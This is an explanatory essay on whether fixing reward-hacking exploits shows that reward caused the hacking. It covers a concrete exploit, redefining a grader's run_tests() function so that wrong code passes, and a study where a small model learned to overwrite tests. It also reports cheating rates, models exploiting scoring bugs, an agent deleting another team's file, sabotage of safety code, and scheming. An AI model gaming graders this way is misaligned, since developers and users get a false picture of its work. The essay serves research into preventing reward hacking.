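# Why removing exploits cannot cleanly separate reward incentives from pretrained dispositions

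## Reward hacking, exploit fixes and the two explanations

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It now affects large language models because developers use reinforcement learning to train them on programming, mathematics and office work. When developers find such a flaw, they usually fix it, and the cheating usually falls. This drop has two possible explanations. The reward may have caused the cheating, as many readers of such results conclude, or the model may have brought the tendency with it from earlier training, in which case the fix removed only the chance to act on it.

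### How a language model learns from reward

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each word fragment in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, using the fragments before it. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, including a forum thread in which programmers swap tricks for getting past an automated check. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in learning systems, describes it as the stage that teaches specialised skills such as maths and coding.

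Reinforcement learning takes place in environments. An environment is a training task together with its files, its tools and its grader, which is often an ordinary computer program. The model produces several answers to the same task, and because it picks each word-fragment partly at random, the answers differ. The grader scores each one. For a coding task it usually runs unit tests, short programs that call the submitted code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones, and it returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the high-scoring answers become more likely next time. In its simplest form the update is

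$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is an answer the model gave, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The reward is $r$, and $b$ is a baseline, commonly the average reward of the answers to that task. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

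The formula includes the grader's score but no term for what the developer wanted. It also acts only on answers the model produced, so reward cannot strengthen a trick that never appears in the samples. The incentive explanation of hacking relies mostly on the first fact, and the pretrained-disposition explanation relies mostly on the second.

### What counts as a hack

Suppose a model is asked to write a Python function that returns the median of a list. The grader assembles one file containing a function called `run_tests()`, then the model's answer, then a line that calls `run_tests()`. An honest answer supplies a median function, but the model could instead supply one that does nothing, followed by a new definition of `run_tests()` that also does nothing. Python keeps the latest definition of a name, so the final line calls the model's empty version, no test fails, and the answer earns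 full reward. Researchers have built training environments around this loophole to study it.

An exploit is any specific flaw in an environment or grader that lets wrong work score as right. In this case, the flaw lets submitted code replace the checker. A fix, or exploit removal, changes the environment or grader so that the exploit no longer earns reward. Here the developer could run the tests in a separate process that the submitted code cannot touch. An attempt is an effort to use an exploit, and a success is an attempt that the grader rewards. A model that keeps writing its own `run_tests()` after the fix is still making attempts, but none succeed.

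A model can exploit a weak grader without tampering with it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and then ran each project's own tests on them. For 14 of 49 tasks, at least one wrong patch passed. On R2E-Gym, a set of training environments, the figure was 4 of 16 with a weaker attack. These figures count flawed graders, which also reward honest mistakes, since a model that misunderstands a bug can submit a wrong patch that passes weak tests. Rajan also found that 134 model submissions passed the flawed tasks about 14 percentage points more often than sound tasks of similar human-rated difficulty. This is good evidence that weak tests inflate scores, although the 14 flawed tasks come from only two projects,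 but it doesn't show how much of the inflation is due to hacking.

Misunderstanding does not explain all reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

### How much current models hack

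Cheating rates differ widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan runs a public benchmark, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that measures how often AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) cheat on ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In reports from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% in the same ranking.

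The benchmark's notion of cheating is somewhat broader than reward hacking as defined above. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also covers agents that cross a boundary while pursuing a goal, such as one that freed space in a shared cache by deleting a file another team was using.

A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants bait in each task, such as a path to a ready-made answer, and counts how often a model takes it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate of any model on CheatBench, at 48.2%. Gray Swan (2026), announcing its own tracker, listed GPT-6 Astra among the models below 10%. Infobae also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5%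 of certain game tasks on CheatBench and 100% of its knowledge-work scenarios. I would not read much into a small gap between two models on either benchmark.

These rates do not establish a cause. A low rate could reflect careful graders during reinforcement learning, fine-tuning that discouraged cheating, a different choice of pretraining text, or test scenarios that do not resemble the flaws the model encountered in training. The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to a causal claim. In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute found no clear link to capability and attributed much of the variation to developers' training techniques. That seems plausible, but those techniques include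 both the rewards and everything that came before them.

### The two accounts, and a mixed one

According to the incentive account, models hack because training rewarded hacking. In the strongest version, a model at the start of training will produce a few hacks among a great many other odd answers, but this matters little because the reward determines which behaviours persist. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, lists among its main findings that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour.

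Reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour with no human precedent. Dharna and colleagues recount how AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. They also cite work on systems that gamed their objectives years before anyone trained a large language model with reinforcement learning. If trial and error can find such strategies from scratch, it should not need examples of human cheating to find an exploit as simple as an empty `run_tests()`.

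According to the latent-prior account, the tendency to exploit exists before the reward, and fixing the exploit keeps the tendency from being expressed without removing it. The starting policy is the model as it stands when a given reinforcement learning run begins, and its prior propensity is the rate at which it attempts an exploit in a given context before earning any reward for it. The strongest version of the account starts from the fact that updates act only on answers the model produces. A hack like the empty test function takes several coordinated lines of code, which random noise would almost never generate. If a model finds the hack early in training, it had probably already learned the idea from text about programming, testing and shortcuts.

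Fixing an exploit changes the environment but does not necessarily change the model. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a case in which Scale AI, an evaluation company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. That drop is not evidence that the models had become less inclined to search for answers.

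A model's "prior" propensity to hack is the propensity it has before a given training run. That propensity may be high because an earlier round of reinforcement learning used an exploitable grader that rewarded hacking. Only the part that comes from pretraining on text is the pretrained disposition. A tendency can therefore predate a particular reward without having come from pretraining.

The mixed view is that hacking at scale needs both a prior propensity and a reward. A toy model makes this concrete. Let a model give only two kinds of answer, hacks with probability $p$ and honest attempts with probability $1-p$, which earn average rewards $R_h$ and $R_s$. Under the simple update above, the expected push on the log-odds of hacking is proportional to

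$$p\,(1-p)\,(R_h - R_s)$$

The push toward hacking is zero if the model never hacks, or if hacking and honest work earn the same average reward. Suppose a hack always earns 1 and honest answers earn 0.5 on average. A model that hacks in one answer out of ten then gets a push about ninety times as strong as a model that hacks in one out of a thousand. After a fix, the hack earns 0 and the push reverses, but its size still depends on $p$, the fraction of answers in which the model hacks. So when attempts are rare, training in the repaired environment does little to remove the tendency, because few of the sampled answers contain a hack.

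*Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told a pretrained model about ways to game the reward, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. The mixed view predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't establish that view because it supplied both the idea and the reward, so it can't show that either was necessary.

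### Origin, maintenance and return

Arguments about exploit fixes often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the behaviour came from pretraining, fine-tuning, an earlier reinforcement learning run or the current one. The second is whether the model would keep hacking at the same rate if hacking were no longer rewarded. The third is what the model would do if a working exploit came back.

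Suppose a model attempts the `run_tests()` trick in 1% of its answers before reinforcement learning, in 90% after training with the flaw open, and almost never after further training with the flaw closed. The initial 1% suggests that the trick originated before reinforcement learning, and the fall from 90% suggests that reward maintained it. Neither number shows how quickly the model would relearn the trick if the flaw were reopened. It might take as long as it did the first time, or it might be back at 90% within a few updates.

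A developer who sees only that reward hacking fell after they removed an exploit can reasonably conclude that the exploit's reward was maintaining the behavior. The usual mistake is to also conclude that the reward created the behavior, or that the behavior won't return.

### What depends on the answer

If the incentive account is right, better graders are enough to prevent reward hacking, at least for models that train with them from the start. The remaining work is mostly engineering, but it is difficult. Rajan tried to repair 11 weak tasks by having a language model write additional tests. Of the 105 generated tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the known correct solution, so they would have penalized correct answers. Once Rajan added a step that discarded such tests and tried again, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. A developer with thousands of environments should expect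 some exploits to survive, but on this account each fix reduces the reward hacking the model learns.

If the latent-prior account is right, a model trained in a repaired environment may still hack in the next flawed one, such as another training task or a customer's codebase where nobody has audited the tests. The developer would then have to change the model as well as the grader, for instance through pretraining data or fine-tuning, and test it in environments with working exploits before trusting it. A low hacking rate in repaired environments would be weak evidence of safety.

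The practical difference between the two explanations is not quite so clear, because a tendency that reward created can also spread to other behavior. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on mild hacks made models more likely to hack in tasks where doing so required serious harm and evasion of oversight. The study used supervised fine-tuning on examples, which may behave differently from reinforcement learning, and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated may have affected the result. In Anthropic's experiment, the model that learned to cheat also sabotaged code for safety research. If effects like these hold up, fixing an exploit after the model has learned to hack would not be enough even under the incentive account, and the developer would face much the same problem as under the latent-prior account.

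## Why a drop after a fix fits both explanations

On the mixed view, whether a model hacks depends on how readily the starting policy attempts the exploit and on whether the exploit earns reward. A developer could in principle change either factor alone, which gives four combinations. The table shows the expected share of answers containing a hacking attempt at the end of training under each account. The percentages are invented round numbers.

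| | Exploit present | Exploit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal prior** | 80% on both accounts | 0% on both accounts |
| **Prior removed** | 80% on the incentive account, 0% on the latent-prior account | 0% on both accounts |

A before-and-after comparison covers only the top row. The developer trains a model with the exploit open and sees an exploit rate of 80%, then closes the exploit and sees a rate near zero. Both accounts predict both results. They differ only on the bottom-left cell, where a model without the prior propensity trains with a working exploit. If reward alone is enough, the model will find the exploit by trial and error and the rate will climb. If the propensity has to be there first, the rate will stay near zero. Fixing more exploits doesn't fill this cell, because every model in the comparison has the normal prior.

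Evidence favors one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis. Suppose someone puts the chance of a large drop after a fix at 95% under the incentive account and 90% under the latent-prior account. Seeing the drop multiplies the odds of the incentive account by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a person who began at even odds ends at 51%. The drop does count against the view that the model would keep attempting the exploit at the same rate regardless of reward, but neither account claims that.

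The table counts attempts because successes fall to zero by definition once the exploit is fixed, but attempts are harder to count. A model might read the repaired harness, notice that the tests now run in a separate process, and write an honest median function. It has then made no attempt, though it might have made one if the harness had looked weaker.

"Prior removed" is an idealisation too. A developer might filter discussions of test-gaming out of the pretraining text, but a model that knows less about tests may write worse code. Its honest answers would then earn less reward, so its reward incentive to hack would be larger than the normal model's. Real interventions will also usually lower the prior propensity to hack but not eliminate it, and whether that matters depends on how fast training amplifies a rare behaviour.

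### Shares that add up to 200%

If a model's hacking requires both reward and its prior, it can't be divided into a share due to each. Suppose a model hacks 80% of the time with a normal prior and a working exploit, and never when either is missing. Fixing the exploit removes all of the hacking, so reward is responsible for 100% of it, but removing the prior also removes all of it, so the prior is responsible for 100% too. Both measurements are correct, even though the shares add up to 200%.

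Assigning each factor a share of the rate makes sense only when their effects add. If the rate were 80% with both factors, 40% with either one alone and 0% with neither, each factor would add 40 points whether or not the other was present, and "half and half" would be a fair description.

The classic source for this argument is Richard Lewontin's paper on genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). Lewontin distinguished two problems that people tend to confuse. Sometimes an outcome has one of two alternative causes, as when a disorder comes either from a single rare gene or from many ordinary ones, and an investigator can hope to find out which. At other times, several causes act jointly on every case, and assigning each a share of the outcome makes no sense. If two men both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks,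 but if one mixes mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who built more of the wall.

The usual way around this is analysis of variance, which divides the spread of an outcome among the factors and their interaction. In the hacking example, with equal numbers of runs in each cell, the overall mean is 20%. Runs with a normal prior average 40% and runs without it average 0%, so the prior shifts the mean by 20 points either way, and so does the exploit. The top-left cell is 20 points higher than these two shifts predict, and that difference is the interaction. The prior, the exploit and the interaction each contribute a variance of 400 to the total of 1,200, so the technique assigns a third to each.

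These shares depend on which runs the experimenter included. If 90% of the environments have a working exploit and half the models have the normal prior, the same calculation gives 82% to the prior and 9% to each of the others, though the model responds to each combination exactly as before. If every model has the normal prior, as in the before-and-after comparison, the exploit gets 100% because nothing else varied.

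Lewontin made the same point about genes. The genetic variance of a trait can be small because genes hardly affect the trait or because everyone in the population carries the same ones, and the variance alone doesn't show which. He also warned that a high genetic share doesn't mean the environment has no influence, since a simple environmental change can alter a trait whose variation is currently entirely genetic. Concluding that the model contributed little because an exploit fix worked is the converse mistake.

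Philosophers of biology mostly accept Lewontin's conclusion about single cases. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that crediting either genes or environment for one individual's trait makes no sense, and then questions whether analysis of variance measures causal strength even across a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples don't clearly separate the effect of a factor from the factor as something measurable. The same objection applies to hacking experiments. A difference between the two rows of the table shows that something about the models' histories matters but not what, so a researcher still has to measure the starting attempt rate or the number of hacking examples in the training text.

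Lewontin's alternative was the norm of reaction, a record of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For reward hacking, the equivalent is the two-factor table with every cell filled, preferably with more than two levels of each factor. Researchers could use it to answer questions such as how far the hacking rate would fall if the developer fixed a given exploit in models with a given prior.

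### How fast a rare hack spreads

The table treats both factors as either present or absent, but training is gradual and a starting propensity can take any value. The toy model from the previous section, in which a model hacks with probability $p$, can show how the two factors combine over time. Let $D = R_h - R_s$ be the reward advantage of hacking and $k$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Reinforcement learning theory gives two standard accounts of how $p$ changes during training, and they differ greatly in how much a small starting $p$ slows that change.

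Both start from the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. Give hacking a score $\eta_h$ and honest work a score $\eta_s$, so that

$$p = \frac{e^{\eta_h}}{e^{\eta_h}+e^{\eta_s}}, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta_h - \eta_s$$

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of hacking. It is 0 when $p$ is 50%, and it falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

The plainest way to train such a model is to move each score in the direction that raises average reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the result: each score changes at a rate equal to that option's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Here the gap for hacking is $(1-p)D$, so its score rises at $kp(1-p)D$ per step and the honest score falls at the same rate. With the resulting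 factor of 2 absorbed into $k$, this is the push on the log-odds from the toy model:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = kD\,p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is small, the push is weak and a given rise in the log-odds also moves the probability itself very little, so $p$ grows at about $kDp^2$. Solving this gives $1/p_t = 1/p_0 - kDt$, where $p_0$ is the starting rate. The right-hand side reaches zero, and the approximation breaks down, at

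$$t \approx \frac{1}{kD\,p_0}$$

which is roughly when hacking takes off. The wait is inversely proportional to the prior. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, identify the extra factor of $p$ as the reason that plain softmax training is slow to adopt an option it has come to neglect, and propose an algorithm that skips it. The problem can be severe in theory. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives worst cases in which the method takes exponentially long or longer to get near the best policy.

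The other version uses the natural gradient, which rescales each update to allow for how strongly the scores affect the model's actual probabilities. The rescaling cancels the factor of $p$. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains, the update then coincides with an older algorithm called multiplicative weights. Each step multiplies the probability of every option by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results to add to one:

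$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p\, e^{kR_h}, \qquad (1-p)_{\text{new}} \propto (1-p)\, e^{kR_s}$$

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the same step in logarithms. Subtracting the honest line from the hacking line removes the rescaling, and the log-odds rise by exactly $kD$ each time. After $t$ steps,

$$\text{log-odds}(p_t) = \text{log-odds}(p_0) + kDt$$

The same formula describes how a fitter variant spreads through a population in evolutionary game theory, where it is called the replicator equation. The prior sets where the line starts, and the reward sets its slope.

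The parameters in the next table are illustrative and do not come from a real training run. The table lists the number of steps until half of all answers are hacks, with $kD = 0.08$ per step.

| Starting rate $p_0$ | Linear log-odds | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 88 | about 14,000 |
| 0.0009% | 145 | about 1.4 million |
| 0.09%, with $D = 0$ | never (stays at 0.09%) | never (stays at 0.09%) |

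If the log-odds of hacking rise linearly by 0.08 per step, a model that starts at a hacking rate of 0.09% (log-odds of −7.01) reaches 50% after $7.01/0.08$, or 88 steps. The rate is still under 5% at step 50 and reaches 93% at step 120, which looks like a sudden onset even though the log-odds climb steadily throughout. Cutting the starting rate a hundredfold adds $\ln(100)/0.08$, or 58 steps, whereas under the plain gradient the same cut makes the wait about a hundred times longer.

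The comparison is a little unfair to the plain gradient, because the two models need not share a learning rate. If the plain gradient's rate is set so that it also takes 88 steps from 0.09%, it needs about 8,700 steps from 0.0009%, against 145 for linear log-odds. A researcher who reduced the prior a hundredfold and trained for 1,000 steps would therefore find complete takeover under linear log-odds, while under the plain gradient the hacking rate would have risen only from 0.0009% to about 0.001%. The takeover would seem to support the incentive account and the flat line the latent-prior account, yet both models contain the same two ingredients. So even when an experiment fills the missing cell of the table with a reduced prior, the result depends on the growth law and the length of the run.

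The smooth formulas also ignore chance. If the starting rate is 0.09%, a training run that samples 256 answers per step will sample a hack about once every four steps. At 0.0009%, it will sample one about every 430 steps. For that lower rate, the linear formula predicts 50% hacking by step 145, when a typical run would not yet have sampled a hack to reinforce. When the starting rate is very small, most of the delay is the wait for the first hack, which varies a lot between otherwise identical runs.

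Neither equation describes a real language model, whose weights affect many kinds of answer at once and whose training software often normalises rewards and gradients. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against AI judges. They found that onset times were close to inversely proportional to the product of the model's propensity and the judge's error rate, as in the plain-gradient formula. This required the patterns to be common, and the researchers had made them so by fine-tuning.

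$D$ need not stay constant either. As the model learns to do the task, its honest answers receive more reward, so the advantage of hacking shrinks. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes a version with a third option, failing the task. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and hacks always work. Suppose the model initially fails in 89% of answers, works honestly in 10% and hacks in 1%. The average reward is then 0.09, and the push on each score is its probability times its advantage: $0.10 \times 0.71$ for honest work and $0.01 \times 0.91$ for hacking. The push on honest work is nearly eight times as large, even though hacking has the higher expected reward.

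In simulations by Geodesic, a research group, a model with a low initial rate of hacking learns honest work first. With enough further training it turns to hacking anyway, because the hack still earns slightly more reward. When the simulation draws finite samples instead of using averages, some models that seemed safe at the start happen to sample a hack early and learn it. Geodesic cautions that such toy models don't prove that language models will behave the same way. The simulations do illustrate why a developer who stops training early could see little hacking in an environment that does nothing to prevent it.

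### What "fixing" an exploit can mean

Developers use the word "fix" for three interventions that support different conclusions.

A developer may train a fresh copy of the starting policy in the repaired environment. Both models then start from the same policy but train on different rewards, so comparing them is the best test of whether rewarding the exploit was needed to bring hacking to a high rate. In the equations, $D$ is zero or negative from the first step. If hacks and honest answers earn the same, the hacking rate stays at 0.09%. If honest answers earn 0.5 on average and hacks earn nothing, the hacking rate falls by an amount that depends on the growth law. Under linear log-odds, it is below one in a million after 88 steps. Under the plain gradient, with its rate set as above, it only halves in that time, to about 0.045%.

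An ordinary evaluation would miss the difference. A model that attempts the exploit 0.09% of the time has about a 40% chance of making no attempts in 1,000 answers. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take around 3,300 answers with no attempts. A hacking rate close to zero in a fresh run therefore doesn't establish that the starting propensity has changed.

Fresh runs are further complicated because closing one exploit may leave others open. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one degenerate answer pattern from the start, the model learned to exploit a different one.

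Alternatively, the developer patches the environment of a model that already hacks and continues training. The comparison is then between the same model before and after the patch. The model has also had more training in between, perhaps on other tasks, so a drop could partly reflect improved honest work. The patch makes $D$ negative, which trains attempts down. In the linear model at step 120, hacking is at 93%. If the patch reverses the reward so that $kD$ becomes −0.08, attempts fall below 1% after about 90 more steps, which a developer might well take for success. If the exploit then reopened, hacking would return to 50% in 57 steps, compared with 88 for a fresh model. Under the plain gradient, it would return in about 8 steps, compared with 88.

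Neither equation contains a memory or a hidden disposition. The patched model relearns faster only because the patch phase stopped at an attempt rate of 1%, well above 0.09%. Fast relearning alone is therefore weak evidence of a dormant disposition, and the researcher needs to know the attempt rate at which relearning began.

A patch also never brings the probability of an attempt to exactly zero, because the softmax gives every option some chance. With the plain gradient, the decline slows as attempts become rarer, because there are fewer left to penalise. In the example, attempts fall from 93% to 1% in about ten steps, then take about 70 more to reach 0.1%.

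The equations can't show what a patch does to the rest of the network, because they track only how often the model hacks and not the knowledge that makes the hack possible. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small scale by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model picked each name about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the two sets held identical questions.

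Barzdukas and colleagues interpret this to mean that training changed which policy the model expressed and left the policies themselves largely alone. The model could still answer the same questions when they carried the label A, so it had clearly not lost the knowledge they required. A patch might work the same way on a model that hacks, suppressing the hacking policy wherever the repaired grader penalises it and leaving it available elsewhere. But the researchers installed Alice and Bob deliberately, and they say the setup may not resemble failures that arise naturally. The result is an existence proof and gives little evidence about how often ordinary exploit fixes work this way.

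The remaining possibility is to harden the test environment and leave the model alone, as Scale AI did when it blocked the benchmark site. This compares one set of weights in two settings. It shows what the model does when the exploit is gone, but no update has taken place and $D$ has no effect. If the model can't tell that the environment has changed, it should attempt the exploit at the old rate and only succeed less often. If it can tell, it may also make fewer attempts, because it sees no opening. In neither case does the developer learn anything about what caused the behaviour in training.

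Reports of exploit fixes do not always make clear which of these happened. A claim such as "hacking fell from 80% to 2% after we fixed the grader" can describe any of them. Interpreting it requires knowing whether the weights changed after the fix, which checkpoint training started from, and whether the percentages refer to attempts or successes.

### Theories that keep both selection and prior

If reward and prior propensity interact, a useful theory of hacking has to include both. Two recent attempts to explain what motivates a model's behaviour include both, and this broader question also bears on how the model will act after a fix.

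Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. It treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside the model drives a given action. To predict which patterns will drive behaviour in deployment, one asks which of them lead to actions in training that cause training to keep them. Three types do well by this test. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or something close to it. Schemers want influence later for some other purpose and score well in training to get it. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives, such as an urge to satisfy visible test cases, that happened to earn reward on the training tasks.

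At their best, all three behave the same way in training, including hacking when it is rewarded. They behave differently when circumstances change. After a developer closes the `run_tests()` loophole, a kludge tuned to that trick can no longer use it. A fitness-seeker would also stop using the trick, but it would have reason to look for another. The hacking rate in the repaired environment would be the same for both.

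Selection can't choose between patterns that earn equal reward, so the outcome depends on the prior. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under plain softmax training, when two patterns tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start gains on the other. Under the natural gradient, the ratio between them stays the same. They also built a model by mixing three policies that stopped answering questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Training on questions from 2025 rewarded the last two policies equally. The model improved on 2025 but still did poorly on 2026, as expected if the more common of the two had won the tie. Further training on 2026 questions improved its answers for that year.

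As its authors acknowledge, the behavioural selection model leaves out many of the specific ways a motivation might arise, as well as the effect of an AI model's reflection on what it wants. One author thinks this reflection may turn out to be the dominant influence. For exploit fixes, the behavioural selection model is mainly useful as a warning that identical drops can have different causes, and it doesn't provide a way to measure which cause is at work.

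A blog post on the "physics" of reinforcement learning, *Physics of RL*, puts related ideas into equations. Its subject is reward-seeking, by which it means that a model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. This differs from reward hacking, since a reward-seeker may find that honest work pays best. In each environment the model reasons this way with probability $p$ and otherwise relies on local habits. If $u$ is the average reward with reward-seeking and $v$ the average without it, the expected reward is

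$$p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

The difference $u - v$, which the post calls the skill gap, corresponds to $D$. In the post, unlike in the simpler equations, both $u$ and $v$ improve with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses each approach, so local habits can close the gap before reward-seeking spreads. Learning also transfers between environments, more strongly when they are similar.

With a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts with an advantage that local habits are slow to erase, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them. With many environments, the outcome also depends on transfer. If reward-seeking transfers well between environments and local habits barely transfer, each new environment strengthens reward-seeking more than the alternatives, and with enough environments it dominates even if its prior is tiny. The post's "critical diversity" is the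 smallest number of environments at which this happens. Each tenfold cut in the prior multiplies that number by roughly the same factor. Simulations in which environments varied in similarity and difficulty gave the same qualitative pattern.

The post acknowledges that its framework sorts every answer into one of two types, adds up transfer effects linearly, and assumes that getting better at the task through local habits doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. The last assumption seems especially doubtful, since a reward-seeker also needs to be able to write code. One reader pointed out that the framework has no penalty for acquiring a skill, so it can't represent a case where reward-seeking is merely an extra burden on top of ordinary competence. The post advises against taking the details too seriously. It suggests testing the framework on small language models whose skill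 gaps and prior propensities researchers set by fine-tuning, because production training runs have too many variables to check each assumption.

Transfer between environments makes exploit fixes harder to interpret, whether or not attempts drop. A developer who repairs one environment out of a thousand changes $D$ only in that one. If the other environments still reward hacking, what the model learns from them could keep attempts high in the repaired one, so the absence of a drop would not show that reward was irrelevant. If most of the others already have sound graders, attempts might fall even in an environment whose exploit nobody has fixed.

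## Studies that remove exploits and measure the drop

### The test-overwriting study

The best evidence that an exploit causes hacking comes from training copies of one model with and without it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did this with the `run_tests()` loophole and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. A first version of the study appeared in December 2025, and a conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added an environment in which the model gives medical advice. Most of this work concerns ways to stop hacking during training, but it also compares Qwen3-4B before training, after training with the exploit and after training without it, which is the relevant part here.

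The tasks are medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. In the latest version, the researchers kept problems that Qwen3-4B failed at least once in 16 tries. That left 1,230 problems, with an average success rate of about 20%. They trained on 992 of them using GRPO, a variant of the update rule in the first section, and held back 238 for testing. Each update used 256 answers, 16 for each of 16 problems.

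An answer earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for being valid Python. A correct solution and a successful hack both earned 3.5, so hacking earned more on average only because honest solutions often failed. At a 20% success rate, an honest answer in valid Python earns about 1.1 on average. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% by the time hacking emerges, which raises the honest average to about 1.55, still far below 3.5.

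In the condition with the exploit, the researchers added a phrase to each problem saying that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". They did not tell the model that it could replace this function.

The researchers scored each answer against both the model's own version of the test function and the real tests, and counted it as reward hacking if it passed the model's version but failed the real tests. Two other categories also contain attempts at reward hacking: correct solutions that replace the tests anyway, and answers that replace the tests and still fail. The remaining answers, correct or incorrect, leave the tests alone. In the latest version, the researchers also changed the function's name during testing, using eleven alternatives, to check that the model had not just memorised the string `run_tests`.

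The hacking rates come from the December 2025 version, which used 200 training steps and three runs per condition. Before training, 0.09% of answers contained a hack or an attempted one. With the exploit open, the model discovered it after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to the test problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests, so about 93% successfully overrode the grader. The model trained without the exploit hacked in about 0% of answers. The latest version uses 400 training steps and ten runs per condition.

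Some of the hacks were blatant, such as a test function that returned immediately. Others printed the test values without checking them, or used a comparison helper that never raised an error. A model might write such code by mistake if it thought the prompt had asked it to supply tests. To check, the researchers tried one prompt that explained how the test function should behave and another that said defining it would override the grader. Hacking still emerged within 200 steps under both, so confusion doesn't explain the behaviour. It reached only about 21% with the more detailed explanation, so the final rate may depend a good deal on the wording, though the researchers ran each variation just once.

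### What the comparison settles

This result is strong evidence for the incentive account. All the copies began with the same weights, and the researchers decided which ones would encounter the exploit, so differences in the models' earlier histories can't explain the gap. The gap is also very large. There were only three runs per condition, but an average of 79% over three runs is possible only if every run ended above 37%, while the runs without the exploit stayed near zero. Opening the exploit caused the rise in this setup, and a developer who had closed it before training would have avoided nearly all of the hacking. A model that overrides the grader in more than nine answers out of ten also behaves very differently from one that tries to do so once in 1,100.

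However, the two conditions differed in the prompt as well as in what the grader rewarded, because only the problems with the exploit included the phrase naming `run_tests()`. The phrase alone did not produce much hacking, since the untrained model rarely attempted it, but it may still have mattered by giving the model the name of the function to override. A run with the phrase and a secure grader would isolate the effect of the reward, and a run with the flawed grader and no phrase would show whether the model could find the exploit without the hint.

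The study also can't show whether the 0.09% starting rate was necessary. At that rate, the first 80 steps would include about 18 attempts for the reward to reinforce. The onset at 80 to 100 steps fits either growth law from the previous section. A much lower starting rate would help tell them apart, but neither condition changes it. The 0.09% also doesn't measure the pretrained disposition, because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-4B to act as an assistant.

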